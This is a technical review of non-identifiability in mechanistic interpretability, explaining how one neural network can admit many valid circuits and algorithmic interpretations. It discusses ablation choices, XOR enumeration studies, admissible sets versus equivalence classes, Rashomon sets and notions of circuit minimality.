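# Reporting sets, equivalence classes and distributions of mechanistic explanations

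## Why one network can have many valid mechanistic explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of the network that produce a behaviour and describes the steps they carry out in terms a person can follow. Researchers usually offer one explanation per behaviour and refer to "the circuit" for a task. Yet several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, in the same network, can pass the same tests. Researchers call this problem the non-identifiability of explanations, by analogy with statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for its parameters. One response is to look for stricter tests. Another is to accept that several explanations pass and report them together as a list, groups of equivalents, a shared core or a probability distribution.

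### Circuits and ablation

A network's computational graph is a diagram of its calculation. Each node is a unit that computes something, such as a neuron or an attention head (the part of a language model that moves information between words), and each edge carries one node's output to another. A circuit is a subgraph running from input to output that a researcher proposes is responsible for a given behaviour.

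*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. The network therefore computes Y = X, but either node alone would be enough to do this, so it is unclear which part is responsible.

Researchers usually test what a node contributes by ablation, which means overwriting the node's value and observing how the output changes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) distinguishes zero ablation, mean ablation (the node gets its average value over other inputs), resampling (it gets its value from some different input) and patching (it gets its value from one chosen input). A circuit is faithful to the extent that the network behaves as before when everything outside the circuit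 is ablated. A circuit is minimal if it passes this test and no smaller part of it does.

In the example, zeroing out B leaves Y equal to X, so the circuit {A} is faithful. Likewise, {B} is faithful, and so is {A, B}, which leaves nothing to ablate. Of these three circuits, {A} and {B} are minimal. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule based only on the network's structure must rank {A} and {B} equally.

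A different ablation gives a different verdict. Suppose X is 0 or 1 equally often, and B gets its value from another random input. When X is 0 and the other input is 1, the network wrongly outputs 1, so {A} now fails a quarter of the time. Counting cases in this way gives the share of trials on which each circuit matches the full network:

| Circuit | Rest set to zero | Rest resampled | Predicting Y after someone sets A or B to 0 or 1 |
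|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| {A} | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| {B} | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| {A, B} | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real models show the same sensitivity. When Yavuz zeroed twelve selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities fell by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' values with their values from other capital questions barely changed this preference, because those values hardly vary from one question to the next.

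The direction of the swap matters too. Noising puts values from a corrupted run into a normal one, and denoising does the reverse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that in parallel, OR-like circuits, denoising finds all the components and noising finds only the output; in serial, AND-like circuits, it is the other way round. The two-copy network shows why. If X = 1 and A is forced to 0, B keeps the output on, so A seems to have no effect. If X = 0 and A is forced to 1, the output switches on.

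### Interpretations and interchange interventions

A circuit identifies only where in the network a computation happens. An interpretation adds the algorithm by mapping the circuit's activations (the values its nodes take) to the variables of a human-readable procedure. In the example, one might read A's activation as "the input is on". A and B always agree in ordinary runs, so the output node Y behaves like A OR B, like A AND B, and like a copy of A. Nobody can tell these interpretations apart by watching the network run undisturbed.

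An interchange intervention tests whether a network corresponds to a proposed algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the value of one node, then runs it on a base input with that node set to the recorded value. They do the same to the corresponding variable of the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs on which the outputs match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) supplies the theory behind the test, under which a network and an algorithm correspond when they have the same counterfactual behaviour. This rarely holds exactly in practice, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats IIA as a graded measure of how close a network comes.

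The two-copy network has four pairs of base and source inputs. When A is swapped, OR matches the network on all four, "copy A" on three and AND on two. The intervention therefore identifies the algorithm in this case, but it may not do so in general.

### Counting every explanation of an XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that hope on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks are multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers, trained on logic gates. The main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A single layer cannot compute XOR, so there must be some intermediate step to explain.

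They followed both routes that researchers take. On the circuit-first route, they listed every circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, ran each one as a standalone network, and kept those that made no errors. They then worked through each remaining circuit layer by layer, assigning to each neuron every logic gate that its activations could represent, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding it. On the algorithm-first route, they wrote down a candidate algorithm and searched for sets of neurons that matched its intermediate variables with an IIA of exactly 1.

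The first route yielded 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The second tested just two candidate algorithms and yielded 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm. IIA therefore did not identify a single algorithm or a single place where the network implements it.

In a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and they list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two neurons, P and Q, feed that circuit's output. One interpretation has the output compute NOT P, and another has it compute Q AND NOT P. These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens for any input to the network. Other interpretations differ in where they divide a neuron's range into 0 and 1. One first-layer neuron is a NAND gate (off only when both inputs are on) if the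 boundary is at −0.003, and a NOR gate (on only when both inputs are off) if it is at 0.321.

On the algorithm-first route, four of the 56 enumerated formulas for XOR had perfect mappings in this network, with twelve mappings in all. Two of the four are rewordings of each other by De Morgan's law and map to the same neurons with the labels negated, so they could fairly be counted as one. The ambiguity is harder to dismiss within a single formula, where either of two neurons can serve as the variable "at least one input is on". Raw totals like 45,543 therefore overstate the number of different ideas about the network, by an amount that depends on what counts as the same explanation.

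In other ways, the totals are too low. The search let each gate correspond only to a single neuron, not to a group. In the larger experiments, it also skipped every circuit that kept 70% or more of the network's components, because there were too many to enumerate. Those circuits have the most interpretations, since the number grows exponentially with circuit size.

Even so, as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

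Training a network on more tasks can reduce the number of valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues kept the hidden layers at three neurons and trained networks on one to six logic gates at once, expecting less spare capacity per task. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and did not change significantly after that.

Enumerating every circuit is infeasible in larger networks, but a single network can still be shown to have many valid ones. The same researchers trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard image dataset, with layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. They cut it at the first narrow layer and searched only the small tail, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the front part can be joined to each of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the front part has at least one. It does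 if a circuit may include the whole front part, which trivially reproduces itself. This is decent evidence that the problem persists with realistic data, but weaker evidence that it persists in wide layers, because the search covered only a tail three neurons wide. In pretrained language models, Yavuz found non-overlapping groups of neurons that each suffice to flip an answer.

### Place, algorithm and estimation noise

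Two explanations can differ in where they locate a computation or in which algorithm they describe. {A} and {B} assign the same copying step to different nodes, while `NOT P` and `Q AND NOT P` assign different algorithms to the same neurons. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a network needs the location, but someone who wants to predict what the network will do on a new kind of input will find the algorithm more useful.

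*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes three problems. Estimation error is variation across random seeds, datasets and settings. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well however much data one collects. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A discovery method that returns different circuits on different runs may suffer from estimation error, non-identifiability or both, and the disagreement alone does not show which.

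More data reduces only the noise, so it can't distinguish mechanisms that predict the same results in every available experiment. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an information distance D* for any claim about a mechanism. D* measures how much one trial, under the best available allocation of experiments, separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D* is above zero, a procedure that is sure to assert the claim eventually, and that wrongly asserts a false one with probability at most α, needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. In the two-copy network, {A} and {B} are at distance zero if trials only set X and read Y. More of these trials would not help tell them apart, but a trial that forces B to 1 while X is 0 would help.

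Most of the multiplicity in the XOR experiments is not noise in this sense. Méloux and colleagues enumerated their candidates exhaustively, so luck in the search cannot explain why 85 circuits pass at once in one network with one set of weights. They also checked whether imperfect training was to blame:

- Training to a much lower error (a loss of 10⁻⁵ or below) produced a modest drop in the number of algorithms that fit. The number of mappings per algorithm did not change.
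- Adding random noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The algorithm-first counts did not move significantly.
- Networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate, without any training, also had multiple explanations.

So the details of training shift the numbers, and sometimes by a lot, without bringing them near one.

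Differences between networks should be counted separately from multiple explanations of one network. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks (networks that read their input step by step) on a parity task. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Because this finding is about 30 mechanisms, treating the 30 circuits as rival explanations of "the parity network" would mistake variation between networks for ambiguity about a single network.

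### One explanation, or all that pass

On the poster for their paper, Méloux and colleagues put the choice as one between changing the criteria and changing the expectation.

The case for changing the criteria starts from realism, the view that a network does implement some particular algorithm. If so, the rivals are mostly wrong, and a good enough test should expose them. The two-copy network bears this out. Add to the faithfulness test the demand that a circuit also predict what happens when someone sets A or B by hand, and only {A, B} survives. In general, for explanations that fit exactly, adding queries can shrink the set of survivors but never enlarge it. Strict criteria sometimes give uniqueness in language models as well. He and colleagues examined five models of the size of GPT-2 small that differ only in random seed, and in each one exactly one pair of its 144 attention heads was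 enough to carry the answer in a name-completion task. (At a higher threshold, 0.95, some of the models need three heads.)

It is hard to know which criterion to add. Simplicity is the traditional candidate, but it cannot separate {A} from {B}. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments either, and they doubt that one extra node is enough reason to discard an entirely different explanation. Interventions are more promising, but they were easy to choose in the example because it was obvious which nodes to set. In a large network, the redundant pathways may be active only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

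Interchange tests also have a weakness in the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this function may be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% IIA on a task they could not perform. Restricting the function to linear maps does not fully solve the problem. A model may have one direction that encodes whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, and a separate direction that pushes the next verb towards singular or plural. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can combine two such directions so that, under intervention, the subject's gender appears to control the verb's number. They found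 such spurious features in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. On their account, a high score is necessary but not sufficient. A stricter test may therefore leave only one explanation, and that explanation may still be wrong.

The first reason to report every explanation that passes is honesty. If the evidence supports explanations A and B equally, a paper that reports only A implies a preference the evidence does not support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when a task is not identifiable, the proper output is the whole class of explanations that fit, and that a realist should agree, because claiming to have found the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

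Pragmatists go further and deny that an explanation needs to be unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this attitude with constructive empiricism, the position in the philosophy of science that a theory must be right about what we can observe but need not be right about what we can't. Researchers can use a feature to predict and steer a model without claiming that the model "really" has it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

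But people also want interpretability to provide understanding, and Méloux and colleagues concede that non-identifiability is a problem for this purpose. Having 45,543 explanations of how a network computes XOR does not obviously help someone understand it better than having none. Pluralists have a partial answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) holds that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of whoever is asking. These arguments support having different explanations for different purposes, but they are less useful for the XOR results, where the explanations conflicted even though Méloux and colleagues had fixed both the purpose and the kind of simplification.

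The pragmatic argument, that prediction and control can do without a unique explanation, also requires the surviving candidates to agree about the prediction or edit in question. Its defenders tend to leave this condition unstated. For example, {A} and {B} are equally good for predicting Y from X, but an engineer who believes only {A} will delete A to switch the output off, and the output will stay on. Checking for agreement requires more than one candidate, which seems the most practical reason for keeping the others.

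## Deciding which explanations belong to the set

Keeping every explanation that passes requires an exact statement of what passing means. For circuits, the admissible set is

A = { C ⊆ G : err(C; D, r) ≤ ε and |C| ≤ k }

The set of circuits is undefined until six things are fixed: the computational graph G, the input distribution D, the ablation rule r, the error measure err, the largest allowed error ε, and the largest allowed circuit size k. The ablation rule supplies values for everything outside the circuit C, and the error measure compares the circuit's behaviour with the full network's.

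Researchers fill in the definition differently. For Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a circuit is ε-faithful if its accuracy on the task is at most ε below the full network's. This leaves the circuit free to be much more or less confident than the network, as long as it picks the right answers. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, uses a graded score:

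F = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupt)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupt))

Y is the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. Y(clean) is Y for the full network, and Y(corrupt) is Y when every edge carries what it would carry on a misleading prompt. F is therefore 0 if the circuit's Y equals Y(corrupt) and 1 if it equals Y(clean).

Both studies use indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Elimadi's choices for GPT-2 small show what a full specification looks like:

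| Parameter | Elimadi's choice |
|---|---|
| Graph | 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, joined by 32,491 edges |
| Inputs | 200 IOI prompts, half with each order of the names |
| Ablation | Values from the same prompt with the two names swapped |
| Error | 1 − F |
| Tolerance | 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, among others |
| Size limit | None; the study reports the size needed |

Average accuracy can hide a circuit's failures on some prompts. Chen and colleagues note that a circuit that is faithful on D is equally faithful on any subset of D, but this does not hold for average accuracy. A circuit that loses ten points of accuracy on one name order and none on the other loses only five on average across the two. Someone who needs the circuit to work on both kinds of prompt should test it on each separately.

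### A four-component example

A toy network has components a, b, c and d. The behaviour requires a and at least one of b and c, while d does nothing. All four are on for every input, and ablation turns off every component outside the circuit. The tolerance is zero and there is no size limit.

Of the 16 possible subsets, six pass: {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {a,c,d} and {a,b,c,d}. Only {a,b} and {a,c} are minimal. Limiting subsets to two components would leave only these minimal ones, and a limit of three would exclude only the full network.

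The set changes if a circuit must also predict what happens when someone turns off b alone or c alone, the kind of requirement that left only {A, B} in the two-copy network. The full network keeps working in both cases, but {a,b} stops without b and {a,c} stops without c, and adding d to either circuit doesn't help. Only {a,b,c} and {a,b,c,d} pass, so {a,b,c} is now the only minimal circuit. The network is the same, but the set has shrunk from six members to two and no longer includes either of the old minimal circuits.

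### A tolerance does not produce equivalence classes

An admissible set and an equivalence class answer different questions. To decide whether a circuit is admissible, one compares it with the full network. To sort circuits into equivalence classes, one compares them with each other, using a relation that is transitive: if P counts as the same as Q, and Q as R, then P must count as the same as R. "Identical apart from d" is such a relation. It divides the toy network's six passing circuits into three pairs: {a,b} with {a,b,d}, {a,c} with {a,c,d}, and {a,b,c} with {a,b,c,d}. (Functional tests of sameness, which compare what circuits compute, give other groupings.)

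"Within tolerance of each other" is not a transitive relation. If three circuits score 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 and the tolerance is 0.5, the first two count as the same and so do the last two, but the first and last do not. No division into classes is consistent with all three comparisons. The admissible set avoids this problem because it compares each circuit only with the full network. If the full network scores 3.4, all three circuits pass, although two of them differ by 0.8. In general, two passing circuits can differ by up to twice the tolerance.

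Rounding produces classes, since "rounds to the same number" is transitive, but it can put close values such as 3.49 and 3.51 in different classes. Chen and colleagues use rounding to prove that a network can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. They approximate a circuit's effect on the outputs as a sum of contributions from its edges, then round each output to a multiple of δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than possible lists of rounded outputs, two circuits must have the same list, so their approximate outputs differ by at most δ. If there are enough more circuits than lists, some pair with the same list must also have few edges in common.

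However, two circuits can be close to each other and both far from the full network, so counting alone doesn't show that either is admissible. For that, the theorem relies on a separate assumption that pruning changes the network's outputs only slightly. The counting argument also stops working on realistic tests. The proof treats each attention head and each MLP as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any one size. The bound on the number of lists at least doubles with every output measured, so from 156 measurements onwards counting no longer guarantees a match. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that such circuits exist.

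### How the test changes the set

Chen and colleagues ran two standard discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to switch off, and they repeated it with different random seeds. ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. For ACDC, they varied only the arbitrary order in which it examined the attention heads within a layer.

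| Method and setting | Edges in the average circuit | Edges in every circuit found | Edges in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |
| Edge Pruning, full-distribution loss | 499 | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

The task loss rewards a circuit for choosing the right name, while the full-distribution loss requires it to match the network's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. The lowest edge overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in the two circuits) was 0.064 between circuits found with the task loss and 0.340 between circuits found with the full-distribution loss. The latter circuits were larger, but their size does not explain the difference, because random circuits of either size would overlap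 by less than 0.01.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the full-distribution loss makes the method look more stable than it is, because it retains edges unrelated to the task. That criticism is fair if the behaviour of interest is the choice between two names. If it is the model's whole prediction, the full-distribution loss is the right one and the task loss admits too many circuits. The choice of loss can also determine whether a typical circuit meets an accuracy threshold. On a second task, completing the documentation of a Python function, circuits found with the full-distribution loss averaged 88.25% accuracy and those found with the task loss averaged 99.75%, so a 90% threshold would exclude the average circuit in the first group.

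The choice of ablation matters at least as much. Under interchange ablation, deleted edges carry values from a prompt with different names, so they still supply everything the two prompts have in common. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to supply that shared information itself, which would explain why it needs about six times as many edges. The number of edges common to all runs also rises, from 174 to 302, but their share of all edges found falls from 29% to 4%. A report that gave only the number of common edges would make zero ablation look like the more consistent test.

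ACDC used the same cut-off in both conditions, but it applies the cut-off to each deletion rather than to the finished circuit, so the two groups differ somewhat in accuracy as well as in ablation. The table also covers only the circuits that the methods found. Nobody has enumerated the admissible set for IOI, and further runs could only shrink the common core and enlarge the union.

The choice of graph affects how different the members look, because two circuits can share most of their nodes but few of their edges. With a search that penalises the reuse of edges, Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits that each score 100% and have an edge overlap of only 4.1%. They call these circuits sheaves, because each does the task alone with everything else set to zero. The node overlap is 64.2%, but much of that is expected by chance. Each circuit includes roughly 70% of all nodes, and two random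 selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

Which explanations belong to the set also depends on the inputs they must cover. When Chen and colleagues barred three particular edges from the search, they could not find a circuit for the mixed IOI task with more than 80% accuracy, but they did find sparse, accurate circuits for each name order separately. A circuit for the mixed task has to handle both orders, so fewer circuits qualify.

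Lowering the tolerance can only remove members, so the sets for 85%, 90% and 95% faithfulness sit one inside the other. How much they shrink depends on the network. Elimadi gave GPT-2 small a further billion tokens of training, in an ordinary version and in "robust" versions that also had to cope with small, deliberately harmful changes to the word representations. Elimadi then ranked the edges by estimated importance and recorded how many of the top-ranked ones were needed to reach each level:

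| Faithfulness | Ordinary model | Main robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 90% | 4,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 95% | 16,000 edges | 2,000 edges |

At 85% the two models seem equally easy to explain. At 95% the ordinary model needs eight times as many edges as the robust one, or about half the graph. At 70%, which Elimadi considers too low to count as a circuit, the ordinary model needs fewer edges, 512 compared with 1,000 for the robust one. The three other robust models that met the study's criteria also had an advantage at 90% and 95%, as did the robust model in a pair trained on a different corpus.

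These figures are coarse because Elimadi tried only certain sizes, each about double the last. They also come from a single ranking of the edges, and a smaller circuit made from lower-ranked edges might pass. Each figure is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest passing circuit, and doesn't show how many circuits pass. Even so, with a limit of 2,000 edges, this ranking gives a passing circuit for the ordinary model at 85% but none at 90%.

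### Markov equivalence

Researchers who infer causes from data have long reported classes of explanations instead of single ones. They draw a causal hypothesis as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. Observational data alone can't distinguish equivalent graphs. Graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with two causes that are not linked to each other.

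The chain X → Y → Z and the fork X ← Y → Z belong to the same equivalence class. Suppose each variable is 0 or 1 equally often, and each effect copies its cause 90% of the time. In the chain, the probability that all three are 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The fork gives the same product, starting from Y. The two graphs also agree on the probabilities of the other seven combinations, and in both, X and Z are independent once Y is known. The only other member of the class is the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z. The graph X → Y ← Z is not a member because it makes X and Z independent when Y is unknown.

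Interventions split the class, since setting a variable by hand affects only what lies downstream of it:

| Graph | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 | Chance that Z = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| X ← Y → Z | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| X ← Y ← Z | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Setting X separates the chain from the other two graphs, which remain indistinguishable. Setting Y separates all three.

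Some questions can be answered before a class is narrowed to one graph. Suppose the only possible experiment is to set Z, and Y does not respond. This rules out the reversed chain, leaving the chain and the fork. Both predict that setting Y to 1 will make Z equal to 1 in 90% of cases. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (2024) distinguishes between identifying a graph and identifying the answer to a query. A query is identifiable if all models that match on the available data give the same answer to it.

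Circuits resemble this case in that richer interventions leave fewer candidates, but they differ in three ways. First, the members of a Markov class are rival claims about an unknown system, and at most one of them has all the arrows right. In a neural network the whole graph is known, and the circuits {a,b} and {a,c} are parts of it that can both be active at once. Second, Markov equivalence is an exact relation, so it avoids the problem with tolerances. Third, given one graph, the rule about links and colliders determines all the others in its class, whereas no comparable rule generates the remaining passing circuits from the first.

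### Rashomon sets

A closer precedent for the tolerance comes from statistics. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. The effect occurs when models that predict equally well rely on different variables. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the Rashomon set as

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : E L(f, Z) ≤ E L(f_ref, Z) + ε }

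F is a class of models, L is the loss on a data point Z, and E is the average over the population. The reference model f_ref can be any benchmark, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict injury severity. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) points out that the set also depends on the loss function and the dataset, although the notation usually leaves them out.

A variable's importance can be reported as a range across the models in the set, rather than as its importance in one model. A model's reliance on a variable is how much its loss rises when a fresh random draw replaces the variable's value. Suppose two variables always equal the outcome, which is 0 or 1 equally often. One model uses only the first variable, another uses only the second, and both predict perfectly. Replacing the first variable with random draws gives the first model a 50% error rate and does not affect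 the second. Reliance on that variable therefore ranges from 0 to 50 percentage points, and anyone who examined just one of the models would have reported only one end of the range.

The same summary works for the toy network. A component scores 1 in a passing circuit if removing it makes the circuit fail, and 0 otherwise. Across the six circuits, a always scores 1 and d always scores 0, while b and c range from 0 to 1. The range for b shows that it is needed in some explanations and dispensable in others, which neither {a,b} nor {a,c} would show alone.

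Such ranges are hard to obtain in practice. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) notes that Rashomon sets require a lot of computation for all but simple model classes, and finds that existing importance measures computed over these sets are unstable.

More data also affects Rashomon sets and sets of circuits differently. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared which variables drove the predictions of the best-performing models on each of five public datasets. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training examples and agreed more as the sample grew. This evidence is limited because the study compared only a few top models per dataset and left neural networks for later work. But explanations can at least converge when the models are retrained on each new sample. A circuit belongs to a network whose weights are already fixed, so {a,b} and {a,c}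 will both pass however many prompts of the same kind one adds.

A Rashomon set also needs no ablation rule, because each of its members is a complete model that makes predictions on its own. A circuit is only part of a network, and it can't make predictions until someone decides what to put in place of the rest. The range of b's importance therefore depends on that decision as well as on the loss, the data and the tolerance.

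### Stating what a claim covers

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* proposes that researchers state the estimand, intervention class and equivalence class of every interpretability claim. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the evidence covers. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that those manipulations cannot distinguish.

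For the toy network, the estimand could be the share of inputs on which a circuit gives the network's output. If the only manipulation is to turn off everything outside the circuit, six circuits are indistinguishable. If turning off b or c alone is also allowed, {a,b} and {a,b,c} are no longer equivalent. If the tolerance ε is above zero, "equivalence class" is strictly the wrong name for the remaining set, and the claim should give the admissible set and its ε instead.

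How finely the evidence must separate the hypotheses depends on how the explanation will be used. The paper suggests minimum standards for representations, the internal coordinates in which a model encodes concepts. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is enough to know the coordinates up to an invertible linear remixing plus a shift, because this preserves whether a flat boundary separates the two groups. Steering a model towards a concept may require identifying only the right group of coordinates, while editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinate. These standards are sensible starting points, but the paper lists the weakest sufficient class for steering and editing as an open question.

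To show that the problem is common, the paper reports a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The wording of roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, and a typical example was writing "the circuit" after showing only that one circuit works. The exact rates deserve little weight because language models annotated the claims. When seven models applied the same codebook, the share of claims they marked as too strong ranged from 34% to 66%.

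The paper also offers a checklist. Authors who use it state the estimand, the kind of evidence their method provides, the kind their claim requires, and whether the first is at least as strong as the second. They also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, the settings they varied to test robustness, and the scope of the claim. The kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are associational (A goes with B), interventional (changing A changes B) and counterfactual (changing A would have changed B in this particular case). The paper applies these labels inconsistently. Its checklist treats "X encodes Y" as an associational claim, while the codebook for its pilot study puts "encodes" in the strongest category. Authors who use the checklist should therefore say what the verb in their claim means.

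The admissible set belongs under "alternatives not ruled out". The paper's sample entry is that other circuits may achieve the same patching effect, which is true of almost any circuit. Listing the other circuits that passed, along with the six parameters of the test, would be much more informative, but this is possible only if someone has looked for a second circuit.

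## Searching for the members of the set

Testing every subgraph finds every circuit that passes for the chosen graph, inputs and ablation. But a graph with n removable components has 2ⁿ subgraphs, which means 256 tests for eight components, about a billion for 30 and about 5 × 10²¹ for 72. Enumeration is therefore practical only for networks like the small XOR ones from earlier, and tiny networks may be a poor guide to large ones. Like Méloux and colleagues, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that wider layers bring more valid circuits. It also reports that training methods that encourage sparsity correlate only weakly with uniqueness.

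### Four notions of minimality

Most searches look for minimal circuits because they are easier to read. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal" using a toy network whose output is the XOR of six components. Component v₁ copies the input x₂, v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing a component means setting it to 0, and a circuit passes if it still outputs x₂ for every input.

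| Notion | What a passing circuit must also satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component makes it fail | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component makes it fail | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it passes | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit in the network has fewer components | {v₁} |

The full network is only quasi-minimal, because it needs v₁ but not v₆. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is not subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which passes. Hadad and colleagues give the first five components as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal. Throughout this report, "minimal" without a qualifier means subset-minimal.

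Someone compiling a set should not aim for cardinal minimality. Sixteen of the 64 possible circuits pass, and five of these are subset-minimal: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. A solver that returns the smallest circuit finds {v₁} and misses the four pairs, which compute x₂ differently.

### What exact methods cost and prove

Weaker notions of minimality take fewer tests to reach. With n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n tests. A greedy search that tries to remove each component once takes n tests. Repeating the greedy search until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality but can take about n²/2 tests. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, these figures are about 15, 32,491 and 528 million.

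One greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The XOR network violates this condition, since {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. A greedy search there removes v₆ and then cannot remove any other single component, whatever order it uses. Every run therefore returns the same five-component circuit, which is not one of the five subset-minimal circuits.

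If the test is monotonic, changing the order is a good way to search. In the earlier network that needs a and at least one of b and c, trying to remove c before b leaves {a,b}, and trying b before c leaves {a,c}. Any order that starts with everything outside a subset-minimal circuit leads to that circuit, so random orders will eventually find them all, although this may take impractically long.

Blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal leaves no passing circuit, offer a more systematic way to search. In the same network, the minimal blocking sets are {a} and {b,c}. Every passing circuit must include at least one component from each, and if the test is monotonic, any circuit that does so passes. The minimal circuits are therefore {a,b} and {a,c}.

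Hadad and colleagues use this relationship to look for the smallest circuit. Their algorithm removes components singly, then in pairs, then in threes, and records which removals break the network. It then computes the smallest group that includes at least one component from every blocking set found. No passing circuit can be smaller than this group, so if the group itself passes, it is cardinally minimal. The algorithm stops at one circuit, but with a complete list of blocking sets, one could find every minimal circuit by listing every minimal group of this kind.

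Their test of faithfulness is also stricter than usual. They give the same input to the full network and to a copy of the circuit, and a verifier (a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs) checks whether any input in a continuous region makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance. The region consists of three sample images with every pixel free to vary slightly. If the verifier proves that no input in it does, the circuit is faithful on infinitely many inputs. The table compares these certified circuits with ones that a greedy search found by checking only the three images themselves.

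| Task | Components | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average size, sampled / certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |

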